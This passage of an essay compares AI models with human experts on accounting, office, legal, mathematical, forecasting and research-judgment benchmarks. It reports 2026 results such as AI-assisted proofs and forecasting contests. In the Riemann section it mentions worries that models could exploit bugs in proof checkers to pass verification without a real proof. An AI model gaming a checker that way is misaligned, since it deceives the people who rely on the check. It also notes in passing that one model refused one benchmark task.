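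In the study, models trained on human text outscored all 12 accountants on structured work, and did so quickly. The best of 12 accountants would on average be at about the 92nd percentile, so a partner at a large firm with a full day to spend might have scored much higher. The maximum score was 100%, so in this design a model could at most match the people who wrote the tasks.

### Office work that needs a human grader

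OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is meant to cover a wider range of office work, most of which doesn't end in a table of numbers that somebody can check. According to Margondai and colleagues, it consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each requires a finished piece of work typical of that occupation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Professionals also graded the results, comparing a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

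Graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the tasks. This figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, for example, that model would score 55%. The best model of 2025 therefore still performed somewhat worse than these professionals, who won just over half of the comparisons outright.

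That result applies to 2025 models. The share had roughly tripled since the previous generation, and Margondai and colleagues consider this trend a sounder finding than the share itself. Models' standing against professionals can change quickly. In the accountants' example, the best models went from below the average accountant to a perfect score in 18 months. A score just under the professional level in 2025 is therefore not a sign that models have plateaued at that level.

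Blind grading protects against prejudice about AI, but graders can still disagree. Agreement among GDPval's graders was limited, according to Margondai and colleagues, and disagreement pulls every score towards the middle. The figure of just under half may therefore understate how much better or worse the models are than professionals on particular kinds of task.

A win rate also gives little information about how a model compares with the best professionals. A future model that wins 90% of its comparisons might beat every professional nine times out of ten, or it might always beat the lower nine-tenths and always lose to the top tenth. The win rate would be the same in both cases, but only the second would fit a ceiling at the level of the best people. To tell them apart, researchers would need to have the same professionals each complete many tasks, rank the professionals, and report the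 model's results against the highest-ranked ones separately.

OpenAI built GDPval and used it to test its own models, among others, and Microsoft also tested its own system. Margondai and colleagues give such results less weight than those certified by outsiders. That seems right, although both companies were open about the main weaknesses of their designs. Margondai and colleagues also object to the popular claim that models do this work about a hundred times faster and cheaper than people, because it counts only the cost of running the model and leaves out the time people spend explaining the task, checking the output and fitting it into the rest of the work.

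Romero and colleagues suggest a reason results could differ between office jobs. When they put models and people on common scales for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, current models ranked higher on knowledge than on the other dimensions. Models should then match professionals sooner in jobs that mostly require knowing the rules than in jobs that require assessing unfamiliar situations.

### Lawyers' work

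GDPval includes lawyers, but its overall win rate doesn't show how models did against them in particular. Fair comparisons are also harder in law than in medicine. A later test can usually confirm the correct diagnosis, but the quality of a contract may become clear only if the parties have a dispute years later, and most never do. Other lawyers therefore have to judge the work, and they may disagree about how cautious a clause should be.

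The choice of lawyers matters as much as the choice of doctors did in Microsoft's study. American law differs between states, so if the questions come from all 50, a model that has read every state's statutes has an advantage over a lawyer who practises in one. The lawyer would be working outside their expertise, like the family doctor faced with the rare cancer. A fair test would give lawyers matters from their own state and speciality, along with the legal databases they normally use.

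To test whether models plateau near expert performance, researchers would have to recruit lawyers whom their peers regard as the best in a narrow field, such as partnership tax, pay them enough to take the work seriously, and find graders who can tell an excellent opinion from a good one. The best graders would be those same few experts. Courts eventually rule on some legal questions, so lawyers and models could instead predict the rulings. That would make the comparison a forecasting contest and remove the need for graders.

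## Results judged by proofs, measurements and events

Some answers can be graded without human judgment. A program can check a formal proof, hidden test cases can score software, and later events can settle a forecast. If nobody knows the answer when a model starts work, the model can't have copied it from its training text, so a correct answer is evidence against the highest version of the ceiling, which limits models to what people have already worked out.

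### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches volume around each point, and where it isn't zero, the map can be undone nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, the whole map can be undone. This is true with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line.

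In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his announcement. It credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. With $u=xy+1$ and $v=3xy+4$ as shorthand, the map that the mathematician John Baez (2026) posted is

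$$F(x,y,z)=\big(y^2uv+zu^3,\;\; 3xy^2v+3xzu^2+y,\;\; 2x-x^3z-3x^2y\big)$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same place, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. At the second of them $u$ and $v$ are both $-\tfrac12$, and the three coordinates come to

$$\tfrac{9}{16}-\tfrac{13}{16}=-\tfrac14,\qquad -\tfrac{27}{8}+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{12}{8}=0,\qquad 2-\tfrac{13}{2}+\tfrac{9}{2}=0$$

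A map that sends three points to the same point has no inverse, so the conjecture is false. Ramos and colleagues also verified the counterexample in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and others verified it in Lean.

Checking the map takes minutes, but finding it was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. People chose the question and recognised what the answer meant, but no one who had worked on the problem had found the map.

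### Unit distances and spanning trees

Two months earlier, a model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to place $n$ points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which make eight such pairs in a line and twelve in a three-by-three grid. Erdős used a much finer grid to get a count that grows slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the best count, written as a power of $n$, has an exponent that approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

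OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model's arrangements of $n$ points contain $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs one unit apart, for a fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. Erdős built his grid from the simplest complex whole numbers, while the model used increasingly complicated number systems. OpenAI consulted outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, to check the proof, and a group of mathematicians wrote a simplified version.

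The model had the idea that everyone else had missed, but the gain was at first very small. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) gives an early value of $\varepsilon$ of about $6\times10^{-38}$. Ignoring constant factors, the extra term $n^\varepsilon$ would reach 2 only when $n$ had about $5\times10^{36}$ digits. Will Sawin, a mathematician, soon sharpened every step of the argument and raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.014, which lets the term reach 2 with about $2\times10^{21}$ points.

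The work behind the spanning tree result of November 2026 was divided similarly. Given a network and the cost of each link, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects everything. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gave a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that finding such a method had been a huge open problem for decades. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on the problem.

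The best earlier method without random choices took about $n\,\alpha(n)$ steps, where $\alpha$ grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. The improvement is therefore of theoretical interest and may never save time in practice. According to the three authors, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They carefully verified the argument and then simplified it. This was a human check, unlike the machine checks of the Jacobian map, but mathematicians have always relied on such checks.

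### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard approximation gives about 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error there can't exceed about 550, and a similar limit holds however far one counts. Formally, the hypothesis is that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on one line.

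In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier attempt by an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it made progress on a related question, the share of zeros that can be shown to lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% do, and the model, drawing on decades of their research, raised this to 67.2%.

On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, which he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code and comes with no readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. No referee could read that in a working life, so confidence in the proof depends entirely on how people checked the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks, which volunteers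 completed within a day or so:

1. The formal statement has to say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
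4. The proof has to be valid. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth check mattered more than it would have a year earlier. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen a model do this without being asked. His own checker, which the volunteers used, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

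Human checking looked slow by comparison. On the same day, a colleague posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician who had used a different approach. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

Alpöge's own part was large. According to the account summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in an easier setting, then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says a key suggestion near the end came from Claude. The work took months of repeated guidance. Because an expert and a model produced the proof together, it is weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can do alone. But unaided experts had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the model evidently supplied something they lacked.

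### Programs that beat an expert's program

When Patel raised Olympiad mathematics as an example of this kind, Sutton replied that a proof follows from assumptions, unlike facts about the empirical world. Software is an intermediate case, because writing it is a matter of logic but running it on new data gives a measurement.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test on 100 scientific coding tasks. Each model started with a working program and had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it, using development data to check its progress. The final score came from hidden test cases, and a model won only if it scored higher than an expert's solution to the same task.

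| Model | Tasks on which it beat the expert solution |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61 |

Claude won by more than five points on 72 tasks, so most of its wins were not narrow. The hidden cases also make it unlikely that the models had merely tuned their programs to the development data. However, each model tried each task only once, and a score of 86 on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is too large to conclude that Claude is better than GPT-6.1 Sol.

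The comparison favours the models, because the expert solutions were fixed and their authors didn't get another 12 hours to respond once a model had overtaken them. Giving both sides the same time and development data would probably narrow the gap on some tasks, though it's hard to believe that it would reverse the result on 86 of them. The tasks also exclude research that requires physical experiments, new data or a person's judgement of the result, which is most of the research Sutton had in mind.

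In optimisation, a model often has to beat a record that people have spent years on. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose programs and keeps those that score best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months. Some of the 36 records it matched may be the best possible, or the system may have rediscovered what people had found and failed to improve on it.

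### Forecasting

Forecasts come closest to answering Sutton, because the world decides who was right and no amount of deduction can settle the matter beforehand. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a series of contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. Negative scores mean that the professionals did better. The figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

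| Season | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The two teams were statistically tied in the summer. If they were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 93% of the time. This figure implies an uncertainty of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be a few points ahead or behind. The 20-point gap in spring 2025 is far outside that range.

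Individually, the professionals still did better than the bots. Four of the ten finished above all 274 bots. With that many bots, a few should have had very lucky seasons, which makes the four professionals' lead more impressive. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding weaker bots to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Averaging reduces errors that differ from bot to bot, so the weaker bots presumably shared many of theirs.

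AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. On 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the news agency AFP reported in October. No AI had won it before. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes such systems, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, and has changed his mind. But one contest with a few dozen leading entrants is a noisy measure, and a bot can revise every forecast daily, which most people can't do.

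In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports a founder's claim that an AI forecaster turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Market prices combine the beliefs of many informed people, so steady profits would suggest that a system's forecasts are more accurate than the market's. Alexander believes the founders he met. But people whose bots lost everything are unlikely to talk about it at conferences, so such stories deserve much less weight than a contest that publishes every entrant's score.

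On this evidence, the best systems forecast about as well as the best people and do not clearly beat them. This result alone doesn't show whether the systems have reached a ceiling at the top human level, are still improving and happen to be passing that level in 2026, or are, like the best people, near the limit that chance sets on forecasting accuracy.

### Selected successes

Companies announce the problems that their models solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results at once, most from a single prompt each. A list of successes doesn't show how many problems the system failed to solve. When researchers fixed the list of problems beforehand, the models succeeded on a minority of them. AlphaEvolve found improvements on 23 of 67 problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of open Erdős problems.

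Selection weakens any claim that models can solve open problems reliably, but a single real discovery is still enough to refute the claim that they can never go beyond the record. The remaining worry is that the famous problems models solve are ones that happen to suit them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's answer that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign for decades, well before anyone knew whether it would suit AI. That seems right. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected to wait until 2035 for one.

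The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, does not look like a rearrangement of known work. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She describes a badly written paper built around a bizarre new code unlike any the field had been using. The Riemann proof seems different. One number theorist told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so much of its power may come from combining more than any one person could hold in mind.

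A better objection is that people posed every question above and, in most cases, had shown over decades that it was worth answering. Even the Jacobian result began with a mathematician's prompt. These results provide little evidence about whether a model can find good questions, an ability that is a large part of what distinguishes the best researchers.

### Work that people had already done

It can be hard to establish whether a result is new. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his progress with Alpöge on closely related problems, and about his dealings with OpenAI. Their work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity. Rumours spread about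 where OpenAI's proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The dispute affects how far the model went beyond what people had worked out, though not whether the proof is correct, because completing the last step of a programme is a much smaller advance than carrying out all of it.

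Hidden prior work is less likely to explain the Jacobian counterexample or the unit distance disproof. Both problems were famous, and the Jacobian map fits on one line, so anyone who had found it earlier would have had strong reason to publish it.

### Many attempts and a reliable check

Computers can try a problem thousands of times. If a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is $1-0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%. The system can use a proof checker to discard the wrong proofs, of which there are about 999 for every right one. Without a checker, someone has to sort through them.

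The number of attempts shouldn't count against the result, since mathematicians as a group also made thousands. But the calculation shows how much of the ability lies outside the text predictor. Most of these results came from a model that developers had also trained with rewards, combined with some mix of long reasoning, tools, a score to guide the search and direction from an expert. Alexander's forecasters are likewise ordinary frontier models inside a program that takes them through a long research process. The discoveries therefore show that human data doesn't set a ceiling on finished systems, at least in mathematics. They don't show whether a pretrained model could have done any of this by imitation alone.

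The calculation also fails if the chance of success on each attempt is zero, because more attempts won't help. The model must be able to produce the right idea at least occasionally, whether it learned to from human text or from later training on rewards.

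## Tasks where frontier models remain below skilled people

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designs puzzles that people find manageable but language models have often failed. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games whose rules the player has to work out by trial and error. People could solve every game, but R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

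That gap has largely closed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. People also remember what they worked out earlier in a game, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison. In the higher-scoring run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after the models learned to win.

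The clearest remaining gaps are in judgment, such as deciding which research is worth doing or whether an argument is any good.

### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They built the test in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question asked what research could help to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed tests for.
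2. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear.

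This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues checked the preferences against the scores of researchers who had not been part of the same discussion. The preferences matched the scores 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly different from guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 17 points below the researchers, with a standard error of about seven points, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

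Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance in TASTE.

Researchers also find this kind of judgment hard. Before discussion, and without the confidence filter, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. On such pairs, nobody could show that a model was worse than a person. The 77% figure applies to pairs where at least one researcher thought the difference was clear.

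The models may also have been right where the researchers were wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. If two equally accurate researchers agree 77% of the time and make independent mistakes, the earlier formula for graders implies that each is right roughly 87% of the time. A model with perfect judgment would then match about 87% of the preferences, far more than 60%. It could score lower only if the researchers shared many of their mistakes.

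Some of the models' errors plainly do not reflect better judgment. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

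That second error explains a lot of Fable 5's low score. The model matched 69% of the preferences on the 74 pairs drawn from different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the other 18. Its score on those 74 pairs was eight points below the overall human figure, a difference that could easily be chance.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest effort setting, up from 48% at its lowest. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. People might also do better with a day per proposal, so it's hard to say how more time for both would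 change the gap.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models showed similar weaknesses in METR's own tests. Two of the tasks depended heavily on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

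The first result shows that models can't yet do this part of METR's work, but without a human baseline it doesn't show how they compare with other skilled people. METR's staff design evaluations for a living and know which ones they still need, so a capable outsider with the same instructions might also have produced little that they could use.

The second result does include people. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on LMCA, a collection of rated arguments, and the November task probably came from the same collection. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built LMCA, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, to study questions that have no known answer and no accepted method for finding one. They reasoned that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often agree on which objections to it are good.

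The collection contains 951 critiques of short texts that each defend a position. Human raters scored every critique on several qualities, such as how central its target is and how well the attack succeeds, and then gave it an overall score between 0 and 1.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, presumably because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.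 The raters gave this critique scores between 0.95 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, accepted the bad critique, rating the attack's success at 0.9 out of 1 and its correctness at 1. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

One of their measures of a model's skill is how well it ranks critiques of the same text. For a text with $N$ possible pairs of critiques, where $h_i$ is the human score of critique $i$, the error is

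$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}|h_i-h_j|\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the model puts the two critiques in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A model that prefers a critique with a score of 0 to one with a score of 1 pays a penalty of 1 for that pair. Reversing two critiques with scores of 0.35 and 0.30 costs only 0.05, so the measure mostly ignores close calls.

The human scores are still partly subjective. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's result depends heavily on how much it agrees with one careful reader. Cooper and colleagues also added critiques that their best model judges disagreed about or had wrongly rated highly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this selection lowers the scores of the models of the time more than those of later ones. However, a model could do well by recognising style, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long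 ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. If models still trail people despite that shortcut, they may be worse at judging the arguments than their scores suggest.

### When an experiment decides who was right

Models do much better when the result of an experiment determines the score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures experiment design and interpretation on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and fine-tuning a model.

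The study separated the ideas from the programming. The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result. It isn't told whether the Researcher is a person. The Researcher then plans the next experiment, and continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of processor time or five days have passed. The final score is based on hidden test data.

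Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had experience directly related to the tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

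The main measure is how efficiently the Researcher uses processor time:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

If the best expert's final score took all 40 hours and a model first reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours to match the best expert's score after 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

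This standard is demanding in one respect, because it compares a model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt. But each task had three experts on average, and the best of three would be at about the 75th percentile of such experts if Jaffe and Sherburn had picked them at random. The world's best researchers could be far better.

The interval is wide because the multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the best expert may still have been well ahead on some tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed its result. On the same seven tasks, Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, with an interval that included 1. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the best model is at least as good as these experts, but much weaker that it is twice as good.

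The experts still did some things better than Fable 5.1. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first repeated the same run to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea halfway.

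Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 of the models' final entries with the published literature, and it found none with a structurally new component. Most of the better entries combined known methods. The experts' entries had no new components either: 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The lack of new ideas therefore doesn't distinguish models from people on these tasks, and 40 hours on one processor may be too little for a new idea to improve the results.

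In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and checked the result on safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

How impressive the agents' lead is depends on how much testing the researchers' ideas received. An agent that can test dozens of variants needs only one of them to work. If the researchers couldn't test and refine their ideas in the same way, some of the agents' lead comes from the extra attempts rather than from better judgment about what to try.

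### Preference against outcome, and feedback against none

Claude Opus 5 took both of the tests with "taste" in their names. It scored near chance in TASTE, but on four of the TasteVal tasks its compute multiplier was 1.12, about level with the best experts. The difference in results must therefore come largely from the tests. They differ in what decides the score and in whether the model can see a score while it works:

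| Test | What decides the score | Score available during the work | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Researchers' preferences | No | Below |
| METR's philosophical arguments | Human ratings | No | Below |
| TasteVal | Experimental results | Yes | Level or above |
| TasteVal with the measure withheld | Experimental results | No | No people took this version |
| Anthropic's alignment failures | Benchmark results | Yes | Above |

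The fourth row helps separate the two differences. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed, but could not see its value or how it was calculated. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. In almost every run, both models built their own tests in response. Opus 5 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly used parts of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

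Losing feedback appears to roughly halve a model's efficiency, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. This doesn't show that Opus 5 performs worse than the experts in the baseline, because they could see their scores and would presumably also have done worse without them.

Models can also partly predict the results of experiments before they are run. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same run, and had them predict the next score. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608 on the study's scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models closed about half of the gap between those two errors. No people made the same predictions, so the human level is unknown here too.

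Feedback about preferences seems to help less. Before testing models, Baig and colleagues gave them examples of the researchers' earlier choices, which helped some models but not others. The models often turned the examples into crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Another difference is that TasteVal supplies the problem, while TASTE includes deciding whether a problem is worth working on. Jaffe and Sherburn say they don't measure this part of research taste. To find out whether models or researchers are better at it, somebody would have to carry out both proposals in each pair. The 92 pairs contain 50 different proposals. If each took one researcher four months, as projects in the fellowship that inspired the proposals do, all 50 would take nearly 17 years of work. Even then, people would have to decide which findings mattered more.

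### Long assignments for clients

Models also score low on long professional assignments, where they have to decide what a client needs as well as do the calculations. A low score shows that a model is below people only if people have attempted the same work under comparable conditions. OpenAI's GDPval made such a comparison, but some of the lowest reported scores have no human results to compare them with.

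The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on work from more than 50 industries. The headline gives no score for people, and professionals might also score low. Licensed accountants averaged only 37% on Mercor's month-end closes, which the best model completed perfectly. A model score of 25% on the Berkeley tasks would be far below professionals who averaged 80% but above professionals who averaged 20%.

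Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, includes 50 tax assignments with a median of 30 files each. The model receives a client's request and records and has to produce a tax return, a review or advice. In one assignment, the client assumes that a silo-services company operates only in Alabama, but a log of the company's crews shows work in five states.

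Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. If every assignment had five attempts, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the order is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The pass rates are low partly because an attempt must meet at least 95% of an assignment's criteria, so a few small errors can fail it, as in Mercor's accounting tasks. On an assignment with 40 criteria, a solver who met each one 87.5% of the time would pass only about 11% of the time, which is roughly Sonnet 5.5's pass rate.

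Surge AI reports pass rates for the models but not for tax professionals. Tax experts wrote the assignments and checked that they could be solved, but, as with Humanity's Last Exam, reviewing tasks doesn't measure how well experts would do if they attempted them.

Some of the individual mistakes would be serious in any tax office, which makes them easier to interpret than the pass rates. Anna, a client in one assignment, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date lets her use a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. She must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she loses the tax break if she sells after August 2027. GPT-6 Astra failed to mention this deadline in all five attempts. In another assignment, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, and Opus 5.5 told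 them they weren't legally married, which Surge AI describes as an unverified assumption.

Opus found Anna's deadline in all five attempts, so Astra's failure on this assignment to raise a problem the client hadn't asked about is not a limit shared by every model trained on human text.

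## Whether progress curves bend at the human level

If human data limit what models can do, improvement should slow as models approach the expert baseline on a task and stay slow after they reach it. Testing this requires a series of models, some below the baseline and some above it.

### How steady progress can look like a plateau

Most tests report a percentage, and percentages flatten near 100 however steadily models improve. Log-odds avoid this. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

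$$\theta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a series of models starts at 50% and its log-odds rise by exactly one each year:

| Year | Log-odds | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

Steady improvement can look like a slowdown or a speedup at the human level, depending on what specialists score. If the ratio of right to wrong answers grows 2.7 times every year, models go from 50% to 88% in two years but only reach 98% in the next two. If specialists score 88%, progress therefore seems to slow just as models pass them. At the same rate, a model that starts at 5% reaches 12%, 27% and then 50% in successive years, so if specialists score 12%, progress seems to speed up just as models pass them.

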